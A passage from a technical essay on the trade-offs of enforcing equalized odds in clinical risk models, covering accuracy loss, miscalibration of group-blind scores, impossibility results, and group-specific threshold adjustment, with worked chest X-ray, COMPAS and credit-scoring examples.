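A model whose only input is z can't apply different cut-offs to the two groups. Its most accurate rule treats all patients as one population with a prevalence of 30%, which again puts the cut-off at 0.42. The resulting decisions satisfy separation because z is class-conditionally invariant by assumption, and they are identical to those of the best separated rule. Adding a separation constraint to this model would therefore not reduce its accuracy, whereas adding one to a group-aware model would reduce accuracy by 2.4 points. Because the loss depends on the starting model, a reported figure means little unless the starting model is also given.

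The natural alternative is whatever the hospital would use if nobody imposed separation. Zhao and colleagues assume that group membership is available during training but not when the model is in use. This supports the group-blind comparison only if the model sees nothing but z, because a model that can infer sex from the anatomy in a chest X-ray can adjust the risk accordingly, even without a column for sex.

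Parikh and colleagues found that unconstrained models keep much of this information. They removed half the women with the condition in question from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to widen the gap in prevalence, and trained models on the remaining data. Probes recovered sex from the models' representations with an AUROC of 0.98 and did equally well among patients with the same label, so the information didn't come from the diagnosis. On five tabular datasets under a similar change in prevalence, the overall probe AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.93.

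A high probe score doesn't prove that a model adjusts for group, because the head may ignore the information. But when base rates differ, using the information reduces the loss that ordinary training minimizes. For medical images, it seems safer to assume that the unconstrained model is at least partly group-aware.

Partial knowledge gives an intermediate cost. Suppose the image contains a marker that identifies the patient's group correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is sick. Among patients whose marker points to group 1, the prevalence is 14%, and among the rest it is 46%. The calculation is then the same as for two groups with these base rates:

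| What the comparison model can use | Mean error | Cost of separation in points |
|---|---|---|
| z and the patient's group | 11.4% | 2.4 |
| z and a marker that is right 90% of the time | 12.3% | 1.5 |
| z and a marker that is right 80% of the time | 13.0% | 0.8 |
| z alone | 13.9% | 0 |

This also shows that when only prevalence differs, a perfect encoder would discard the marker and keep z. The resulting representation is class-conditionally invariant, and the best decisions based on it are as accurate as any that satisfy separation. Requiring invariance, which is stronger than separation, therefore doesn't increase the error rate any further. However, the model can no longer adjust its predicted risks to each group's base rate, even if the hospital wants to show doctors accurate risks and equalise only the decisions.

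### The cost in predicted risks

An error rate depends on the threshold and doesn't measure how confident the model was. Log loss avoids both problems. For each person, it is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 1 bit per person, and one that always gives the actual outcome a probability of 100% has a log loss of 0.

The smallest average log loss that a model can reach with some information is the conditional entropy of Y given that information, written H(Y | ·). Withholding the group from a model that already has Z therefore costs

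H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, A) = I(A; Y | Z),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable saves in predicting another. An original derivation, using only the chain rule of information theory, turns this into something easier to read. The chain rule lets us split the information that Z and Y together carry about the group in two ways:

I(A; Z) + I(A; Y | Z) = I(A; Y) + I(A; Z | Y).

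Under class-conditional invariance, I(A; Z | Y) = 0. Rearranging gives

cost of withholding group = I(A; Y) − I(A; Z).

I(A; Y) depends only on the groups' sizes and base rates, and I(A; Z) is the part of that information that the representation keeps. So among invariant representations of the same patients, one that reveals more about group loses less accuracy, because it reveals group only through the outcome, which is what the hospital wants to predict.

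If the base rates are equal, I(A; Y) is zero and no accuracy is lost. None is lost if Z determines Y either, because Z then carries all the information that Y does. For a yes-or-no outcome, these are the only two cases, because the odds L(z) × π_a / (1 − π_a) can be equal across groups with different base rates only if L(z) is zero or infinite, which means that z determines the diagnosis.

In the example, the entropy of the outcome is 0.881 bits at the overall prevalence of 30%. Within the two groups it is 0.469 bits and 1 bit, which averages 0.735. The difference, I(A; Y), is 0.147 bits, and since I(A; Z) can't be negative, the increase in log loss is at most about 0.15 bits per person. Numerical integration over z gives an actual increase of 0.07 bits, from 0.39 to 0.46. About half of the information that the diagnosis provides about group is still present in z.

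An auditor could use the identity to bound the loss without training a group-aware model. I(A; Y) can be calculated from the base rates. A probe that predicts group from Z gives a lower bound on I(A; Z), because a better probe could only raise the estimate. Subtracting this estimate from I(A; Y) gives an upper bound on the loss, apart from sampling error. If the representation is only approximately invariant, the auditor must also add I(A; Z | Y), the group information that remains among people with the same outcome. This term is harder to bound from above because a weak probe underestimates it.

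### Why AUROC within a group misses the loss

Many medical studies report AUROC separately for each group. When only prevalence differs, this measure can't register any of the loss. Taking logarithms of the odds formula gives

log-odds of disease = ln L(z) + ln(π_a / (1 − π_a)).

The last term is the same for every member of a group, so adding it moves all their risks up or down together and leaves their order unchanged. AUROC within a group depends only on that order, so it is 0.921 in both groups whether or not the model has group membership as an input.

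Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use the same fact to study a change in prevalence over time. They show that if the within-class distributions stay fixed, adding a constant to the log-odds within each group is enough to keep the risks accurate, and each group's AUROC stays the same.

AUROC over the whole population reflects some of the loss, because it also compares sick people in one group with healthy people in the other. In the example, it is 0.945 for the group-aware model and 0.921 for the group-blind one. A study that reports only the AUROC within each group would find no difference between the two models, although the group-blind one makes about a fifth more mistakes.

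The largest achievable value of TPR − FPR also does not depend on base rates. In both groups, the best cut-off on z is 0, which gives a difference of 68 percentage points. Matsui Smola and Smola use this difference as their measure of predictive signal for yes-or-no decisions. This suits their purpose of comparing signal with unfairness, but a hospital that wants to know how many more patients it will misclassify needs the error rate or a cost-weighted version of it.

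### Accuracy still differs between the groups

Even after enforcing separation, the hospital misclassifies 9.8% of group 1 and 18.0% of group 2. The 8.2-point gap matches Zhao and colleagues' formula, |π₁ − π₂| × |FPR − FNR|, which here is 0.4 × 0.205. Because the model misses sick people at a higher rate than it refers healthy ones, the group with more sick people has the higher error rate.

Zhao and colleagues point out that equalized odds and equal accuracy can hold together if FPR equals FNR. In the example, this happens when the common cut-off on z is 0. FPR, FNR and the error rate are then all 15.9% in both groups. Moving the cut-off there lowers the error rate in group 2 by only 2.1 points and raises it in group 1 by 6.1. The mean error is 4.4 points above that of the group-aware model, almost twice the increase from separation alone. Zhao and colleagues train their models to minimise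 the balanced error rate, which gives FPR and FNR equal weight regardless of prevalence. In this symmetrical example, that would also put the cut-off at 0.

They also prove that when decisions satisfy equalized odds only approximately, the gap in accuracy is at most |π₁ − π₂| × (FPR + FNR) plus twice the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. The FPR and FNR in the first term are taken over the whole population. For the common cut-off at 0.42, the bound is 14.4 points, well above the actual gap of 8.2.

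The remaining gap can matter for privacy as well as fairness. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, considers an attacker who compares a model's accuracy on two groups to infer which one it was trained on. Naidu's defence fine-tunes the model on data from the other group with a penalty for unequal error rates. This can't remove a term that Naidu writes as Δπ × (TPR + FPR − 1), where Δπ is the difference in base rates. Since TPR is 1 − FNR, this term equals the quantity in the formula above. On law-school data with a large difference in base rates by race, the defence halved the accuracy gap but couldn't close it.

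Naidu's results for COMPAS show that error rates can become more equal between groups while accuracy becomes less equal. Fine-tuning reduced the larger gap in error rates between black and white defendants from 37.5 to 15.4 points, but the gap in accuracy rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points. Someone who monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the model had become slightly less fair.

### A lower bound from the selection rates

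The costs so far require knowledge of the feature. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a bound that needs only the base rates and the gap in selection rates. If a decision satisfies separation and the overall prevalence is p, then

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − |s₁ − s₂| / |π₁ − π₂|),

where s_a is again the referral rate in group a. The proof is short. The error is p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR, which is at least min(p, 1 − p) × (FNR + FPR). Under separation, the gap in referral rates divided by the gap in base rates equals |TPR − FPR|. Since FNR + FPR equals 1 − (TPR − FPR), it is at least 1 − |TPR − FPR|, and the bound follows.

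In the example, the common cut-off gives referral rates that differ by 25.6 percentage points. The lower bound on the error is 0.3 × (1 − 0.256 / 0.4), or 10.8%, and the actual error is 13.9%. When p is below one half, the bound is exact if the hospital never refers a healthy person. Here the bound is below the actual error because the FPR is 7.7%.

The bound implies that a separated decision can't be accurate if its referral rates are much closer together than the base rates. It doesn't measure the accuracy lost by requiring separation. For a perfect test, whose referral rates equal the base rates, the bound is zero.

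That makes the bound useful for checking claims. Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a model with equal error rates, an overall error of 10%, and referral rates of 20% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The referral gap is a quarter of the gap in base rates, so the error must be at least 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5%, and the vendor's figures can't all be right. Because the hospital knows both referral rates, it can also calculate the error exactly. Under separation, s_a = FPR + π_a × (TPR − FPR) in each group. Solving the two equations gives a TPR of 42.5%, an FPR of 17.5% and an error of 29.5%, only slightly below the 30% the hospital would get by referring nobody.

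## What happens to predicted risks

Suppose the hospital prints a predicted risk on every X-ray report. Two patients, one from each group, have X-rays of a kind that is equally common among sick and healthy people. The likelihood ratio L is 1, so the image leaves each patient's risk at their group's base rate, 10% for the first patient and 50% for the second. A model that computes its score from an invariant representation has to give both patients the same number. If the groups are equally large, the best number is the overall prevalence, 30%, which is three times the first patient's risk and well below the second's.

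### A constant error in each group

Write logit p for the log-odds of a probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), and π for the overall prevalence. To a model that sees only an invariant Z, all patients belong to one population with prevalence π, so its best score r satisfies

logit r = ln L(z) + logit π.

By the odds formula used earlier to calculate the loss of accuracy, the log-odds of disease for a member of group a are ln L(z) + logit π_a. Subtracting one from the other leaves

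true log-odds − reported log-odds = logit π_a − logit π.

The X-ray has dropped out, so the error is the same for everyone in a group. It is −1.35 in group 1, where the score is too high, and +0.85 in group 2, where it is too low. For the three kinds of X-ray, the numbers are:

| X-ray | Reported risk, both groups | True risk, group 1 | True risk, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9% | 2% | 18% |
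| Doubtful | 62% | 29% | 79% |
| Abnormal | 91% | 74% | 96% |

A constant error in log-odds produces errors of different sizes in percentage points. In group 1, the reported risk is 32 points too high for a doubtful X-ray and only 6 points too high for a clear one. The relative error is largest for the clear X-ray, whose reported risk is more than three and a half times the true risk. The average reported risk is 20% in group 1, where 10% of patients are sick, and 40% in group 2, where 50% are.

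As with accuracy, the error is usually larger for the smaller group. If group 2 made up a tenth of patients, the hospital would report a risk of 14% for an uninformative X-ray, which is nearly right for group 1 but far too low for group 2.

A developer can move the error from one group to the other, for example by making the score exactly right for group 1, but can't shrink the gap between the groups. If a score satisfies separation, each value r has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, however badly the score was trained. The odds of disease among people with score r are that ratio times their group's base-rate odds. At every score, the groups' true log-odds therefore differ by logit π₂ − logit π₁, which is 2.2 here. The claim is easy to test because predicting this difference requires only the base rates.

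### The offset in trained models

Parikh and colleagues report the data needed for this test. For each group, they fitted the constant that best corrects the model's log-odds, then took the difference between the two constants. They did this for unconstrained models and for models trained towards class-conditional invariance at the strongest setting. All seven tasks have the artificially widened base-rate gaps described earlier. The predicted offsets below are calculated from the formula and the paper's rounded base rates.

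| Task and groups | Base rates | Predicted offset | Measured, unconstrained | Measured, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema on chest X-rays, women / men | 20.5% / 30.9% | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Cardiomegaly on chest X-rays, women / men | 8.5% / 16.0% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| High income (Adult), women / men | 6% / 31% | 1.95 | 0.32 | 1.80 |
| High-level occupation (Dutch census), women / men | 20% / 62% | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
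| High violent crime, areas with fewer / more black residents | 15% / 69% | 2.53 | 2.10 | 2.34 |
| Credit default (Taiwan), women / men | 12% / 25% | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), white / black defendants | 24% / 54% | 1.31 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

The two chest X-ray tasks, edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), fit the formula closely. The errors slightly exceeded the prediction, by about one standard deviation across training runs for edema and two for cardiomegaly. As predicted, the aligned models overestimated risk for women, who had the lower prevalence, and underestimated it for men. For cardiomegaly, the average predicted risk was about 12.0% for women, of whom 8.5% had the condition, and about 14.3% for men, of whom 16.0% did. For edema, the average predicted risks were about 25.5% for women and 28.6% for men.

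The offset also grew as Parikh and colleagues strengthened the alignment. For edema it was 0.17, 0.39 and 0.58 at the weakest, middle and strongest settings, and for cardiomegaly it was 0.25, 0.59 and 0.74. This is good evidence that the alignment caused the miscalibration. The representations were not fully invariant, since probes could still predict sex from Z among patients with the same label with an AUROC of about 0.6. But the formula requires only a separated score, and probes on the score did hardly better than chance, at 0.51 to 0.52. Marginal alignment gave even larger offsets, 0.80 for edema and 0.96 for cardiomegaly.

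The tabular results fit the predictions less closely. The measured offset was below the prediction in four of the five datasets, as expected if the alignment was incomplete. Most of the unconstrained models were already far off before alignment. On the Dutch census data, alignment moved the offset only from 2.00 to 2.05. That model had no column for sex, and the other features predicted it only moderately well, so the model had never adjusted its risks to each sex's base rate. On Adult, where the features largely reveal sex, the unconstrained offset was 0.32 and alignment raised it to 1.80. As with accuracy, the harm from invariance depends on how much the model could use group membership before alignment.

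### Only a perfect score avoids the conflict

When base rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy both separation and calibration by group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved after the COMPAS dispute. Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof that uses only averages.

Let m₁ be the average score among sick people and m₀ the average among healthy people. Under separation these are the same in both groups, so the average score in group a is

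π_a × m₁ + (1 − π_a) × m₀ = m₀ + π_a × (m₁ − m₀).

If the score is calibrated in group a, its average there must equal the base rate, because a fraction r of the people with each score r are sick. Hence π_a = m₀ + π_a × (m₁ − m₀) in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

π₂ − π₁ = (π₂ − π₁) × (m₁ − m₀).

The base rates differ, so m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so m₁ must be 1 and m₀ must be 0. Every sick person therefore has a score of 1, and every healthy person has a score of 0.

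The conclusion also holds if the hospital's average score is too high by the same number of points in both groups, because that number cancels in the subtraction. It still holds if we require sufficiency instead of calibration, because a sufficient score can be relabelled to make it calibrated, and relabelling preserves separation.

The proof requires only equal averages, so a developer gains nothing by matching just the average score within each outcome instead of seeking full separation. Parikh and colleagues tried this on the Dutch census data. With a strong enough penalty, the gaps between the sexes' average scores disappeared, but the larger gap in error rates rose from 5.5 to about 8 percentage points. Calibration also became much worse. The difference between base rate and average score was 22 points larger for one sex than for the other without the penalty, and 41 points larger with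 it. The base rates themselves were 42 points apart. By the equation above, m₁ − m₀ can have been no more than a few points, so the model apparently satisfied the penalty by giving nearly everyone the same score.

Real scores satisfy both criteria only roughly, and Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a version for that case. Let c_a be the base rate in group a minus the average score there, and let g be the larger of the two gaps between the groups' average scores, one among sick people and one among healthy people. Then in either group

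|π₁ − π₂| × average of |R − Y| ≤ |c₁ − c₂| + g.

Suppose the hospital wants each group's average score to be within 1 point of its base rate and g to be at most 2 points. The right-hand side is then at most 4 points, and dividing by the base-rate gap of 0.4 shows that the score must lie within 10 points of the true outcome on average. The hospital's score is 17 points away in group 1 and 24 in group 2, so the hospital would need a much better test. If the base rates were only 2 points apart, the same tolerances would not limit the score's error. The conflict is therefore severe when base rates differ widely and prediction is mediocre.

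### When treatment depends on absolute risk

Wrong risk estimates do the most damage when the rule is to treat everyone above a fixed risk. Doctors in the United States, for example, use a patient's estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind such rules in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. Suppose treating a sick person does good B and treating a healthy person does harm H. Treating someone with risk r is then worthwhile when r × B exceeds (1 − r) × H, so the best threshold is H / (H + B). This threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, so if the risks are calibrated and the benefits and harms are the same in both groups, the same threshold is best for both.

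A separated score breaks this link. Suppose the benefit of treating a sick person is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, so the treatment threshold is 10%. A patient with a reported risk of 10% has a true risk of 2.8% in group 1 and 20.6% in group 2. Under the same threshold, patients in group 2 therefore need about seven times as much true risk as patients in group 1 to qualify for treatment.

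Net benefit, a standard measure in clinical prediction, quantifies the harm. It counts the sick people whom a rule treats and subtracts t / (1 − t) for each healthy person it treats, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, it subtracts 1/9 for each healthy person. Of 1,000 people in group 2, 550 have clear X-rays, and 100 of those are sick. Their true risk is 18%, but their reported risk is 9%, so none of them gets treatment. Treating them all would add 100 − 450/9 = 50 to the net benefit, as much as treating 50 more sick people and no more healthy ones.

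Lowering the threshold to 5% moves the harm to group 1. In that group, 830 of every 1,000 people have clear X-rays and a true risk of 2.4%, but the hospital now treats all of them because their reported risk is 9%. This reduces net benefit by about 23 per 1,000. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* also used a 5% threshold to evaluate its models, because missing a recurrence matters a great deal in follow-up care.

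*Designing equitable algorithms* gives figures for a real decision, diabetes screening. With race and ethnicity excluded from the inputs, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be screened when they could expect to be worse off for it. Although separation was not imposed on this model, the errors again arise because groups with different risks share a score. The patients who lose out include members of the higher-risk group.

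*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a scoping review, describes a cardiovascular model that its developers trained on the records of over 250,000 patients to reduce differences in score distributions between groups of patients with the same outcome. Among people who developed the disease, the distance between men's and women's score distributions fell by about two thirds, though the training had a negligible effect on differences by race. The review counts the reduction as an improvement in fairness by that metric, but the metric does not measure whether the predicted risks are right.

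Pfohl and colleagues trained cardiovascular risk models in several ways, including one that penalized differences between groups' score distributions within each outcome, and compared the net benefit to patients by race, ethnicity, sex and existing illness. The fairness objectives typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. This held whether or not the groups' error rates differed. The result is strong evidence against imposing separation on a risk score for statins, provided that the recorded outcomes are equally reliable in every group and that no shortage of resources restricts the choice of threshold.

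*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) recommended auditing clinical models with fairness metrics only where someone can relate the metrics to the effect of the treatment. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) turns this recommendation into a criterion. It compares each group's net benefit before and after a model is introduced, and aims to raise the lowest. If capacity is unlimited, the hospital can use the best model for each group without making any group worse off. If it can't treat everyone above the best threshold, giving more places to the worst-served group may reduce the total benefit, and the hospital then has to choose between helping that group and maximizing the total.

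### Recalibrating to each group's base rate

If the error is one constant per group, the hospital could simply remove it. In probability form, the corrected risk for a patient in group a is

r′ = (π_a / π) × r / [(π_a / π) × r + ((1 − π_a) / (1 − π)) × (1 − r)].

Adjusting for base rates correctly changes a reported risk of 30% to 10% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. A doctor who knew the base rates could make this adjustment by hand. When only prevalence differs, invariance therefore preserves all the information needed by a user who knows the patient's group.

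But the corrected score no longer satisfies separation. The correction lowers the log-odds of everyone in group 1 by 1.35 and raises those of everyone in group 2 by 0.85, so sick people's scores now have different distributions in the two groups. The average corrected risk among sick people is 46% in group 1 and 75% in group 2, and among healthy people it is 6% and 25%. By the theorem, any correction that calibrates the score for both groups must give up separation unless the corrected score predicts perfectly. A hospital that applies one treatment threshold to the corrected risks will again have the unequal error rates it set out to remove.

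A hospital could keep the calibrated risks for doctors to read and equalise error rates only in the decisions, by using a different cut-off for each group. This does not require an invariant representation.

### Calibrating everyone to the same prevalence

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) doubt that calibration by group is the right aim. They point out that calibration by group treats the groups differently, because it ties each one to the prevalence in its own training data. They propose calibrating every group to the same reference prevalence instead. When the groups differ only in prevalence, the best score from an invariant representation is calibrated this way, with π as the reference. On this view, the apparent errors of −1.35 and +0.85 are the intended result.

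Their evidence comes from models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, and a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen built training data in which three quarters of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and three quarters of the others did not. They then tested an ordinarily trained model on the exceptions to this pattern, patients with pneumothorax but no drain and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating its predictions to the same prevalence for patients with and without drains raised the AUROC on these cases to 0.73, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on the cases that followed the pattern.

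The test set for this comparison had only 100 images, but the effect is large, and the argument is convincing for chest drains. The link between drain and disease came from how Kina and Petersen assembled the training data and was absent from the balanced test set, so a model calibrated to that link was calibrated to the wrong population.

It's much less clear that the argument applies to sex or race. If the disease really is five times as common in group 2, a patient there with an uninformative X-ray has a 50% risk, and a report of 30% will mislead anyone who acts on it. Kina and Petersen suggest only that their aim may be more desirable for fairness, and leave the implications to future work. The case for this aim is strongest where the difference in recorded prevalence is an artefact, for example because doctors have underdiagnosed one group.

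A hospital could also avoid misleading anyone by relabeling the score. Doctors are used to tests that measure the strength of the evidence, which they combine with what they know about the patient. A separated score can be used the same way if the report describes it as the risk at a reference prevalence of 30%, not as the patient's own risk. But doctors who then take the patient's group into account will be making group-aware decisions, so separation will not hold for how patients are treated, even though it holds for the printed score.

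### Hidden differences in severity

So far we have assumed that sick people look alike in both groups. If they don't, matching distributions causes a second distortion, which can occur even when base rates are equal and which no constant will correct.

In the earlier example of unequal severity, suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, shows on the X-ray, and is spread evenly between 0 and 60 among sick people in group 1 and between 40 and 100 among sick people in group 2. An encoder can keep information about severity and still match the groups by recording each sick patient's rank within their own group. The middle patient in each group then has the same encoding, although one has a severity of 30 and the other 70. Two patients who both have a severity of 50 get very different encodings, because the one in group 1 is more ill than 83% of that group's sick patients and the one in group 2 is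 more ill than only 17%.

Petersen and colleagues point out that patients with the same encoding also receive the same predicted risk. Advanced disease is usually easier to tell from health, so an unconstrained model would be more confident about the patient at 70 than about the patient at 30, but the aligned model must give both the same risk. The encoder would also have to infer group from the image to produce these ranks, so removing group from the representation may require a model that uses group more than before.

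The paper's other example is a difference in task difficulty. If breast or fat tissue obscures the disease more often in one group, a well-behaved model should give less confident predictions for that group, even at the same stage of disease. Invariance requires the same spread of confidence in both groups. The encoder can't add detail missing from an image, so the surest way to match the groups is to discard detail from the group whose images carry more information.

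There is little evidence about how often this happens to patients. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a study of models that predict prolonged opioid use, warns that fair representations may obscure characteristics specific to a group, but it did not train any such representations. The chest X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues used labels without grades of severity, so they could not show whether patients at different stages of disease had the same encoding. A hospital can correct the prevalence offset with two base rates, which it probably knows. To find or undo this second distortion, it would need records of how ill each patient was, which the label does not include.

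## Equalising error rates at the decision threshold instead

A hospital that wants equal error rates in its referrals can adjust the cut-offs without changing the representation or the score. It trains the most accurate model it can, then picks a referral rule for each group so that TPRs and FPRs are each equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues proposed this adjustment when they introduced equalized odds. It equalises error rates for only one decision, so it can't replace invariance for a data owner who releases encodings. But a hospital that controls its own referrals should try it before retraining the model, because it takes little effort.

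### ROC curves and the region both groups can reach

When the hospital lowers its threshold, it refers more sick people and more healthy ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the FPR on the horizontal axis, the TPR on the vertical axis and one point for each threshold. The curve runs from (0%, 0%), where the hospital refers nobody, to (100%, 100%), where it refers everybody. The area under the curve is the AUROC.

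With only three kinds of X-ray, the curve has two points between those ends. Referring only abnormal X-rays gives (2%, 50%), and adding the doubtful ones gives (10%, 80%). The hospital can reach other points by randomising. If it refers every abnormal X-ray and tosses a coin for each doubtful one, it gets (6%, 65%). Randomising can reach any point on the straight lines joining neighbouring points, and any point between those lines and the diagonal, where decisions are no better than guesses. This region is the convex hull of the curve. The slopes of the three lines are 25, 3.75 and 0.22, which are the likelihood ratios of the three kinds of X-ray.

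Each group has its own curve and its own region. Under equalized odds both groups must sit at the same point, and that point has to lie in both regions. The adjustment then takes four steps:

1. Using patients the model was not trained on, draw the ROC curve of each group.
2. Find the region that lies under both curves. At each FPR, its upper edge is the lower of the two curves.
3. Choose the point in this region with the lowest total cost of errors.
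4. For each group, find the threshold that produces this point. If the point lies below the group's curve, use two thresholds: refer everyone above the higher one, nobody below the lower one, and a fixed share of the people in between, chosen at random.

In step 3, if every mistake counts equally, moving up the curve reduces errors as long as the slope is above (1 − p) / p, where p is the overall prevalence. With a prevalence of 30%, this ratio is 2.33, so the hospital stops at (10%, 80%), the rule it started with.

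Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because it equalises only the TPR. Each group can stay on its own ROC curve, with a threshold that gives the same TPR, and if the curves are smooth, no referral has to be decided at random.

The hospital can choose the thresholds using only the score, group and outcome of a sample of patients, without their X-rays or access to the model's internals. It then needs each patient's score and group to apply them. This second requirement is harder to meet, because many organisations don't record group, and some records are wrong. If a model infers from the image that a patient belongs to group 2, but the hospital has recorded group 1, the hospital will compare a group 2 risk with a group 1 threshold. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a framework that extends this kind of adjustment to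 settings where the decision-maker doesn't know the group.

The method can be crude when a vendor supplies only a yes or a no. Each group's curve then has a single point between the two ends, and the hospital can only overturn some of the vendor's answers at random. In ProPublica's rounded error rates for COMPAS, black defendants are at (45%, 72%) and white defendants at (23%, 52%), and neither group can reach the other's point. The best point both can reach is about (39%, 62%). To get there, a court would have to randomly relabel about one in seven higher-risk black defendants as low risk and about one in five low-risk white defendants as higher risk. The error rate would rise from 36% to 38% for black defendants and from 33% to 38% for white defendants. Using the full 1 to 10 scores should give better results, because they offer more thresholds.

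Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true risk given a person's features and group, some adjusted rule has the lowest expected loss of all rules that satisfy equalized odds, including rules with full access to the features. Every decision computed from a class-conditionally invariant representation satisfies equalized odds, so none can have a lower expected loss than that adjusted rule. If the score is only close to the true risk, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest gap between the two scores' error rates at any threshold in any group. A score whose error rates are off by 2 percentage points everywhere therefore raises the expected loss by at most 5.7 points, and probably by much less.

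### What a lender would give up

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and black. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Their imagined lender makes money on a group of borrowers only if at least 82% of them don't default, so lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have paid. They calculated the share of the maximum profit that the lender would keep under each rule:

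| Rule | What is equal across groups | Profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for each group | Nothing | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | The score required | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of non-defaulters who get loans | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same, and share of defaulters who get loans | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Share of everyone who gets loans | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores predict default best for white people, and under equal opportunity the lender can still use that accuracy to avoid white defaulters. Under equalized odds it can't, because defaulters in other groups would then have a better chance of a loan than white defaulters. The lender has to classify every group as badly as the one it predicts worst, so it lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters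 in every group.

Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome, partly because it makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see. It is far more common than default on one new loan (18% against about 2% at the usual cut-off for prime loans), so the percentages are not a forecast for a real bank. Their ordering is more informative. Most of the cost of equalized odds here comes from requiring equal FPRs in addition to equal TPRs.

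### Calibrated risks with two thresholds

In the example with one normal feature and base rates of 10% and 50%, both groups have the same ROC curve because the feature has the same distribution among sick people in each group, and likewise among healthy people. A calibrated, group-aware score keeps that curve and changes only the risk at each point. The best common point, with an FPR of 7.7% and a TPR of 71.8%, corresponds to a risk of 21% in group 1 and 70% in group 2. The hospital can therefore equalise error rates by referring people above their group's threshold, without randomising any decisions.

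| | Calibrated score, one threshold | Separated score, one threshold | Calibrated score, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, group 1 / group 2 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 21% / 70% |
| Equal error rates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean error | 11.4% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Log loss, bits per person | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Risk reported for an uninformative X-ray | 10% / 50% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 50% |

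The referrals in the last two columns are identical, so using two thresholds recovers none of the lost accuracy. But it preserves the risk estimates, so a doctor who reads the report, or a colleague who uses the score to decide on a different treatment, sees the right number.

Separate thresholds also make the policy easier to see, which some hospitals may not welcome. In group 2, 265 of every 1,000 people have a risk between 21% and 70%. The hospital refers none of them, though it would refer a member of group 1 at the same risk. With the separated score, exactly the same people go without a referral, but the printed risks hide this because everyone appears to face a threshold of 50%. Anyone who finds the two thresholds unacceptable is objecting to equalized odds itself, and using an invariant representation won't resolve that objection.

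### Calibrated risks with one threshold

Some organisations produce scores but don't set the thresholds. A credit bureau can't tell a bank to approve one group at 21% and another at 70%, and a bank that trusts the scores will apply one cut-off to everyone. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) ask when such a producer can supply scores that are calibrated in each group and still lead to equal error rates. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because they require the score to be calibrated but only the decision to satisfy separation.

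Call the user's cut-off t. Everyone flagged has a reported risk of at least t, so if the score is calibrated in each group, at least a fraction t of the people flagged in each group have the outcome, and fewer than a fraction t of those not flagged have it. Any decision that meets these two conditions can also be produced by a calibrated score. In each group, the producer can report the actual risk among people flagged for everyone flagged, and the actual risk among the rest for everyone else. The cut-off will fall between these two numbers.

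Under separation, only the strictest case of each condition matters. The low-prevalence group has the lowest risk among people flagged, and the high-prevalence group has the highest risk among people not flagged. Writing β for the base-rate odds π / (1 − π), the conditions become

TPR / FPR ≥ t / [β_low × (1 − t)] and (1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR) > β_high × (1 − t) / t.

Take t = 50% in the normal example, where β is 1/9 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. The first ratio must be at least 9, and it is 9.3. The second must be above 1, and it is 3.3. So the hospital can do it, with these scores:

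| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk among people referred | 51% | 90% |
| Risk among people not referred | 3% | 23% |

The scores are calibrated, and a single threshold of 50% gives equal error rates, but the scores lose much of the information about individual risk. People in group 1 with true risks from 21% to 50% now have to receive a score of at least 50%, and the hospital can keep the scores calibrated only by pooling these people with others at higher risk. The average risk of everyone referred in group 1 is barely 51%, so almost all of those referred must get nearly the same score, and a doctor could no longer use it to tell a patient at 25% risk from one at 90%.

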